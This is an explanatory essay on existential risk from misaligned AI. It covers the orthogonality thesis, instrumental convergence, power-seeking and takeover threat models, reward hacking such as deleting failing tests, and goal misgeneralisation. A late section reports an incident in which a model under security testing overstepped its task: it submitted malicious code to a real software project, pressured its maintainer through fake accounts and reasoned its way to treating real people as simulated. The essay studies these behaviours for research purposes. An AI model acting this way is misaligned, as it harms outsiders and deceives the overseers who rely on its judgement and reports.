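# How a highly capable AI with the wrong values could cause an existential catastrophe

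## What the concern is and the terms it uses

Existential risk from misaligned AI is the possibility that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, that some of these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future as a result. The argument for taking this seriously is that an AI system can be very good at achieving goals that are bad for people, and that a capable enough system of this kind could do irreversible harm.

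Researchers disagree sharply about this concern. According to *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed a public declaration that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński's *Position* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calling such fears "ridiculously overblown". The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, because several key terms have a narrower meaning in this debate than in ordinary speech.

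### Intelligence and goals

In this debate, intelligence means skill at working out how to achieve goals across many kinds of task. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier defined it similarly, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. In everyday English, people also use the word for good judgement about what is worth doing. By that standard, someone who devoted a lifetime of brilliant planning to counting the sand grains on one beach would be a fool. Bostrom's definition doesn't include this judgement, so a machine that did the same job with unmatched ingenuity would count as highly intelligent.

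A definition cannot show that clever machines will have bad values, and Bostrom does not use it for that. The orthogonality thesis is the separate claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and it needs its own defence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the usual terms for the levels of AI ability at issue. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

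A final goal, or value, is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone does for its own sake. People with goals as different as raising children and restoring a boat both file to stay out of trouble, and both would stop if the government abolished the form. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would generally have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

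### Misaligned, mistaken or misused

A misaligned system is one whose goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers and users intended, in ways that matter to people. Misalignment is hard to separate from ordinary failure. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes them by the source of the problem. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged which way a price would move, its designer did not intend the loss, but the system made a mistake while pursuing the right objective. Misaligned behaviour is also unintended, but the system carries it out competently. Carlsmith compares the mistake to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

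The distinction matters because progress in AI can reduce the harm from mistakes while increasing the harm from wrong values. A more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes, but if it has the wrong values, it is also better at acting on them.

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way of telling whether behaviour comes from bad objectives or from other faults, and he doubts that the distinction is always deep. The word "intended" is also imprecise. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, did not foresee its individual moves, but they did intend it to play well. These problems weaken claims about borderline cases more than claims about the cases that worry Carlsmith, in which a system lies about its goals or resists a shutdown that its operators are entitled to order.

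A system may also be misaligned before it has done anything wrong. Carlsmith calls a system "practically" aligned if it does not misbehave on the inputs it will actually receive, and "fully" aligned only if it would not misbehave on any physically possible input. Similarly, an accountant who would embezzle if given access to the funds is untrustworthy even if he has never had that access.

Not every misaligned system threatens humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town could be seriously harmed, but humanity's survival would not be at risk. Misalignment becomes an existential concern when it leads a system to seek power, as this one would if it also broke into outside computers to improve its planning or fought the engineers trying to take it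 off the grid.

In misuse, the harmful aim belongs to a person rather than to the AI. A dictator might use a perfectly obedient AI to crush all opposition, and the result could be terrible and lasting, but the AI would be doing what its user wanted. Some cases are mixed. For example, a fraudster might trick a commercial chatbot into writing malicious software, which is what he wants but not what the developer intended. People normally class this as misuse, which is sensible because the plan was his.

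Researchers use the word "alignment" for several things, and Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people ask of it, so a model that invents facts is to that extent misaligned. Social judiciousness uses a standard independent of the developer's wishes, so a recommendation system that maximises clicks as its designers hoped is still misaligned if it feeds addiction or polarisation. Takeover avoidance concerns what a highly capable system is steering the world towards, and whether people could stop it.

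These ideals can conflict in practice. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent. Jha and colleagues note that researchers worried about takeover may consider this a step backwards unless it comes with specific safeguards, since a model that better understands its own situation is better able to deceive its overseers. When a company announces that its new model is "better aligned", it may therefore mean only that the model follows instructions more closely, which is weak evidence about the risk of takeover.

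The argument for existential catastrophe uses the takeover sense of misalignment, the sense in which the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared, around 2016. Jha and colleagues define a misaligned system in this sense as one that optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. This definition needs amending because it leaves out whose intentions the system serves, so a system that faithfully carried out a terrorist's plan would count as misaligned. That case would be classified as misuse if the definition included the intentions of developers and users, as Carlsmith's includes those of designers.

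### Neither consciousness nor malice

None of this requires an AI system to feel anything. A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if its choices steer towards some outcome and adjust to keep doing so when circumstances change. A chess program can have the goal of winning without enjoying it. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to be a threat, because developers train systems for increasingly complex strategic behaviour whether or not those systems are conscious.

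A misaligned system also wouldn't need malice to harm people. Rendall and colleagues repeat the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of a hydroelectric project manager, who may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. The system might likewise harm people because it uses resources they need. Carlsmith adds that harming people could also become useful to the system if they try to stop it or compete with it. Bostrom dislikes even the word "drive" for an AI's instrumental goals because it suggests a human-like inner urge, which people don't need in order to pursue instrumental goals such as filing tax returns.

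### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Its permanence distinguishes it from other disasters, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a disaster is existential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. One per cent of today's population of roughly eight billion is 80 million people, and on Parfit's figure they would have at least another billion years of a habitable Earth in which to rebuild.

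Bostrom estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people at a time could live sustainably for a billion years, each for about a century, the total would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives. This estimate gives future lives the same weight as present ones, which many people reject. They would still have reason to fear extinction in their own lifetime, since it would kill them and everyone they know.

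Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), separates "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or learn to live with, from "terminal" ones. A war or plague that killed billions might be endurable in this sense. A catastrophe could also be terminal with most people still alive, if they had permanently lost any say in what happens next. Disempowerment means humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive.

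Bostrom also insists that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse of civilisation must explain why the survivors would never recover, which is difficult for most disasters. For AI, the proposed explanation is that the cause of the disaster would remain active and work against repair. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up and contain but is not trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would be.

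Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition of existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys the candidates, including definitions based on lost potential and on lost expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability). Carlsmith points out that if any drastic fall in expected value counts, then merely learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought could be an existential catastrophe. Human extinction qualifies on any of the usual definitions, and so does a permanent takeover by machines that care about nothing of value. It is harder to say whether a takeover qualifies if the machines' future would be partly good.

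### How the argument took shape

In 1951, Alan Turing speculated that thinking machines might one day take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, was the first to propose how this could happen. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all such activities could design better machines than humans can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful about this and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that later writers often omit this condition, and reports from Good's long-time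 assistant that Good eventually changed his mind about the explosion.

Good did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even a system with a harmless goal will tend to develop harmful instrumental goals unless its designers prevent it. For example, a chess robot has reason to resist being switched off because it cannot play chess without power. Bostrom's 2012 paper combined this point with the orthogonality thesis, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the combined argument to a wide audience.

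Carlsmith recast the argument in 2021 as six premises, relying less than earlier writers had on a sudden intelligence explosion or a single dominant machine. He gave each premise a probability and estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which he raised a year later to more than 10 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more pessimistic, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute has said that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. This view differs greatly from Carlsmith's, although the two are not directly comparable because his figure also allows for the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070.

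### The chain

Stripped of the features on which these writers differ, the argument runs as follows.

1. People build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems have the wrong values: final goals that conflict with what their developers and users intended.
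3. Those values give the systems reasons to seek power.
4. A misaligned system, or a group of them, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition.
5. Humanity loses control of its future.
6. The loss is permanent, and most of what that future could have been goes with it.

A critic can accept any of these steps and deny the next. Someone may agree that AI will become extremely capable but reject the rest of step 1, expecting collections of specialised tools that do not plan to do the work. Someone else may accept that AI systems will plan but expect training to remove their bad goals. The misaligned grid controller that never considers seizing power is a counterexample to any strict version of step 3. One objection to step 4 is that a misaligned system would have rivals, including AI systems that work for people. Carlsmith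 himself thinks that humans might detect and correct even quite serious failures before losing control, much as accidents at nuclear plants led governments to pull back from nuclear power. Finally, a critic may hold that people would eventually regain control, or that a future controlled by machines would not be so bad.

Showing that one step is false would defeat this argument, but it would not show that AI is safe. Carlsmith treats his estimate as a lower bound for power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. Step 4 is the clearest case, because many misaligned systems of similar strength might compete and bargain with one another and still exclude people, without any one system ever being in charge. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have not benefited from the fact that no single human rules the world.

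## Whether high intelligence brings good values

If enough intelligence guaranteed good values, a highly capable AI could not have the wrong ones, and the chain would break at step 2. Many people find this idea natural because clever people tend to reason better about most things, perhaps including morality. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives opposing examples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis.

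Human examples are weak evidence about whether intelligent machines would have good values. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of minds that could exist. If intelligent humans tend to be decent, the cause may be something in human biology or upbringing that an AI would lack.

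### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means "at right angles". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point represents a possible agent.

The thesis would be false without the words "more or less". Bostrom notes that a very simple system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong adds that an agent could not function if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. He therefore defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's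 own intelligence. These exceptions do little to reduce the danger, because many dangerous goals are simple and do not refer to the agent's intelligence.

### Possible, easy or likely

People often confuse three claims about highly intelligent systems with bad values. The possibility claim is that such systems could exist. The ease claim is that they would be no harder to build than benevolent ones. The training claim is that the methods developers use do not steer systems towards good values.

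The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have bad values. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. He separately writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

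The argument for existential risk requires that a highly capable AI with the wrong values be possible, but not that it be easy to design, because people can produce by accident things they would struggle to design. For example, many farmers have accidentally bred herbicide-resistant weeds by spraying their fields year after year, though few could have engineered one.

The argument also needs a weak form of the training claim, that training does not instil good values reliably enough. Even if training produced good values nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one of ten independently trained systems had bad values would be about 65 per cent.

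*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from orthogonality that a very capable system does not necessarily care about human welfare or the moral good, so developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that it will behave as if it does.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of orthogonality is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in 2003. It is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people. It could understand that its makers wanted only a modest number of paperclips, and explain why they would find its plans horrifying, but it would use this knowledge only to make more paperclips. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing paperclips without giving it any reason to stop.

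The example is a thought experiment about what is possible and a poor forecast of what companies will build. It is mainly useful for distinguishing between knowing what people value and valuing it.

### Whether beliefs can motivate

One argument against the possibility claim is that a very intelligent agent would discover what is right and that this discovery would motivate it to act accordingly. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume denied the second part, holding that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. For example, most people who learn that a mushroom is poisonous won't eat it, because they want to live, but a murderer who learns the same fact may serve it to his victim.

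If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, moral knowledge alone would not give a paperclip maximiser a motive to spare anyone. Many philosophers think he was wrong, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if he was. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override the motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be designed so differently from humans that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, yet is still very good at bringing about a particular outcome.

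### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong tries to avoid disputes about the nature of morality by asking which agents someone could construct. His four-step argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its environment and chooses actions to maximise a reward signal. No real computer could run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power.

1. Any measurable goal can serve as a reward signal. The agent receives a reward when the world moves closer to the goal, and none when it does not.
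2. AIXI would pursue whichever signal it received with the same extraordinary skill, so in theory extreme intelligence can go with any measurable goal.
3. Suppose that an agent like AIXI had some goal G and set out to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If it could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though its designer is not.
4. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goal G every such attempt would fail, even if a human society spent a million years on the project with huge resources.

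Armstrong finds this denial extraordinary, and adds that it would also imply that a well-resourced society determined to achieve G could not do so. But a society that achieved G would show only that intelligent agents can pursue G competently, not that they can value it for its own sake. For example, a society could devote itself to making paperclips because a tyrant had threatened to destroy it otherwise, but its final goal would be survival, and it would stop once the threat had gone. Step 3 is also conditional, and someone who believes that advanced reasoning and good values are inseparable will expect the design to fail. That person must still explain what would go wrong, and it is hard to see why a planner that could work out how to cure diseases could not apply the same methods to making paperclips.

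For systems that people could actually build, Armstrong defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little. He starts from the wide variety of human motives, which include those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can probably build it with any goal that some human has had, and then go beyond those goals. For example, he imagines taking an AI modelled on a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that changing goals in this way is speculative.

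Armstrong's argument is little help in predicting which goals the first advanced systems will have. He expects their developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and regards the orthogonality thesis mainly as a warning that developers cannot rely on intelligence to give a system good values.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose preferences seem irrational although he makes no factual mistakes. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony the next day over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will hate it as much as anyone would.

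Parfit thought that this man's preferences were irrational. If Parfit was right, final goals can be irrational, as well as the means to them, and perhaps a perfectly rational machine could not have making paperclips as its only goal. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational in Parfit's sense without being unintelligent, since he could still be superb at predicting and planning. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, and a machine that was irrational in Parfit's sense could be just as dangerous.

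This reply mostly works, but the case is harder than Bostrom suggests. On Monday the man would pay to exchange Wednesday's headache for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to change back. He would then have his original headache and less money. His odd preferences therefore make him worse at getting what he wants over time, unless he plans around them. Some goals may interfere with planning in this way, but the paperclip maximiser's goal does not, because it stays the same from day to day.

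### If there are moral truths

According to a more ambitious objection, a superintelligence would have to be good because of the nature of morality. Dung attributes this objection to the mathematician Olle Häggström and sets out three premises. The first is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The second is that these truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them. The third is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together, these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

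The premises have respectable support. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards its denial, externalism. At most about 41 per cent can therefore hold both realism and internalism, and the share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

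Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others think stronger motives can defeat moral ones, as when someone believes he ought to return a lost wallet but keeps it because he is broke.

Dung's main reply grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory, perhaps well enough to teach it, but feels no motivation to act on it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but say that they use moral words only in a borrowed sense and don't make genuine moral judgements.

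If a superintelligence declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could deny that it had sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but they could not infer that it would stop. Dung adds that, on these accounts, the amoralist lacks the right kind of motivation, which is independent of intelligence.

A moral realist might answer that an agent who doesn't care about suffering doesn't understand what suffering is, and so lacks knowledge that a superintelligence would have. This is a serious position in philosophy, but at most it would show that a paperclip maximiser shouldn't be called a "superintelligence", not that its lack of understanding would make it less able to take control of the world.

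Some realists are more cautious. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share moral values. It also notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, so the existence of moral laws does not guarantee that anyone will follow them. And a moral AI would follow the objective values whether or not people wanted it to, so it might be good and still disobey its designers.

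### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. But they argue that both claims are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

They argue that "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But people who predict that superintelligence would escape human control are imagining general intelligence like that of humans, only much greater. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning, and let the child win.

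If intelligence is purely instrumental, a superhuman Go program may be no more dangerous than existing ones, which have no information about the world beyond the board. But if intelligence is broad enough for the program to realise that it can't win once someone turns it off, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

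Dung answers that a superintelligent Go player may be able to understand that some things matter more than Go. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but it doesn't rule out an intelligent system reasoning about morality. The Go player might even write excellent essays on why human life matters more than Go. But when it considers whether to change its goal, it will judge the change by the goals it already has, and by that standard caring less about Go would usually be a mistake. The thought that it can't win when switched off affects its plans because it wants to win, but the thought that some things matter more than Go isn't connected in this way to anything it wants.

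I think the right reply to the charge of ambiguity is that one meaning of intelligence, broad skill at achieving goals in the real world, is enough for both premises.

Müller and Cannon can still point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Dung offers two explanations. One is that a human's final goals are basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which people don't revise. This is unconvincing, since hunger strikers override that drive for a principle. His other explanation is that training may fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of humans. This is more plausible, but it depends on how developers train the system. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore still bears on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, even if it fails to show that one is impossible.

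The philosopher Steve Petersen made a related argument in a 2017 essay, "Superintelligence as Superethical". The goals people would want an AI to have are too complex to write down in advance, so the system would have to learn them, which would require reasoning about its own goals. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would also see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning about what it wants could then include what others want, which would make that reasoning ethical.

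Petersen offers this as a reason for hope rather than a proof, and it applies only to systems that have to work out complex goals, not to one that has already settled on making paperclips. It is also doubtful that seeing the boundary between itself and other agents as blurred would lead a system to care about them. A paperclip maximiser might agree that the boundary is arbitrary and still favour whichever agents make paperclips.

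### From possible to likely

Critics also object that showing an outcome is possible does not show that it is likely. A fair shuffle could leave a pack of cards in perfect order, for example, but this is very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that hostile superintelligence is possible and then proceed as if they had shown it to be probable. The objection is correct about any argument that goes straight from orthogonality to danger.

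Some critics go further and argue that intelligence and good values tend to develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, which Railton supports partly with evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If Railton is right, a highly intelligent system without moral sensitivity might be possible but unusual. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to separate intelligence from values because evolved intelligence is full of them. On its account, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But an organism's needs are not the same as morality. For example, a tapeworm's needs shaped abilities that harm its host.

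Evidence from language models, the systems behind chatbots, is more directly relevant. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested AI models on ethical decisions drawn from science fiction and concluded that progress towards general intelligence naturally brings common sense, making the paperclip scenario unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models show a good deal of moral understanding and so are less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction.

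These findings weaken an old story about AI risk, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns its owner into paperclips because it doesn't understand that the owner would object. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence produces good values. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then trained them further to behave acceptably, so their good answers may come more from this training than from intelligence. The answers also show what a model understands, while the orthogonality thesis is about which goals it pursues.

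Dung finds some evidence that intelligence and goals are independent in reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. For example, some game-playing systems have found ways to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only certain rewards can, intelligence would place some limits on goals.

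Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might make a system kinder to people. The system might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting kindly disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is likely to be enough without deliberate effort by designers. The first is especially fragile, since a system that treats people well only because it needs their help loses that reason once it can manage without them.

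### A model that judged one way and acted another

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI models had taken unauthorised action against real people during its security tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case, and AISI's follow-up experiments, published in October, showed a gap between that model's judgement and its conduct. In the original test, the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

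In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise, which suggested that it had made an innocent mistake about whether they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. During a long task, the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the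 limits of the task.

After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, so the information that someone would be hurt had no visible effect on whether it attacked. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only three of 25 runs.

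Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

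Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that he was not. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. A model that was merely confused should sometimes have erred in the other direction.

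Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and when it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles. Later Anthropic models tried to deliver the code in at most 1 per cent of runs, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not say whether the models' values had improved.

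An AI system's correct answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of how it will act during a long and difficult task. This case supports Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation, but it isn't a pure example of a system knowing an act was wrong and doing it anyway. The model gave its moral verdict when asked, but during the attack it often reasoned that the target was simulated, or did not consider the harm at all. People who rationalize their actions behave in much the same way, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such people really know that what they are doing is wrong.

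The experiments cannot settle the dispute about moral realism and motivation, because three rival accounts fit the same transcripts. Externalists can say that the model made a sincere moral judgement that failed to move it. Strong internalists can say that its answers were never sincere moral judgements, since they didn't move it. Those who think that other motives can defeat moral ones can say that the wish to finish the task was stronger. The model was also answering questions about who would be harmed and what the exercise allowed, which can be answered correctly without judging what one ought to do. Finally, Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence, so a philosopher who expects a far better reasoner to be good can attribute its failures to an immature mind.

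The cause of the gap matters more to the risk argument than its philosophical description. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They could not test this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training process.

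## How training can produce values nobody intended

A modern AI system gets whatever goals it has from training, not from lines of code written by developers. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human text. Developers then give it tasks and conversations, score its behaviour, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They choose the text, the tasks and the scores, but they don't directly choose the goals that result, and nobody can yet read those goals reliably from the numbers. Mythos 5's apparent motivated reasoning could have arisen this way without anyone wanting it.

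Unintended values can arise in two main ways. In reward misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that fits the training cases equally well.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Suppose a company trains a model to fix faulty software and rewards it whenever a program passes all its tests. A model that deletes the failing tests earns the same reward as one that repairs the program. If deleting tests is easier, training will tend to strengthen that habit. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

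Developers make such mistakes partly because the things they care about are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a site that recommends content. Its designers may care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and variety are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. A reward based on what the designers can measure will therefore leave out some of what they want. Using human judges instead of a formula helps, but the judges will reward whatever they approve of, including work with mistakes they fail to notice.

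### Learning a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was correct, since the agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always earned the full reward in training.

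Developers can tell the two problems apart by checking how their reward would score the bad behaviour. A model that deletes tests gets full reward, so the reward is faulty. The CoinRun agent gets nothing when it runs past the coin, so the reward is correct and the fault is in what the agent learned. A single system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

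In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use the term only for systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into a pit as soon as the coin moved would not count, because it would not be pursuing any goal competently. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting, and that its actions be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a mechanism that isn't optimising for anything.

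Behaviour does not always reveal which goal a system has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and the researchers needed further experiments to show that "go right" was the better explanation. They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Because the target was always both yellow and a line, the agent could have learned to seek either feature. When they let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials they counted.

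A system can also come to value something that was only a means to its intended goal. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. Langosco and colleagues made keys scarce during training, with twice as many chests as keys. When they then reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

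### Why a small error can matter more as capability grows

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why greater capability can correct an AI's mistakes but not its wrong values. Its example is a system with one component that predicts the results of the system's actions and another that judges how good those results would be. Better predictions help the system avoid blunders, but they also help it reach outcomes it wrongly rates as good if its judgements are biased.

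Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy, a stand-in goal that counts only some of these features, and the machine maximizes it.

Suppose a machine divides a budget of 10 units between food and water. The true value of a division is the amount of food multiplied by the amount of water, because neither is useful without the other. The proxy measures only the amount of food.

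| Food (the proxy) | Water | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the machine starts with 2 units of food and can shift only 3 more, it raises the true value from 16 to 25, which is a good result for its owner. A stronger machine with the same goal continues to 10 units of food, which reduces the true value to 0. Good results from a weak system are therefore poor evidence that a stronger system with the same goal would be safe.

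Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it further to raise the proxy.

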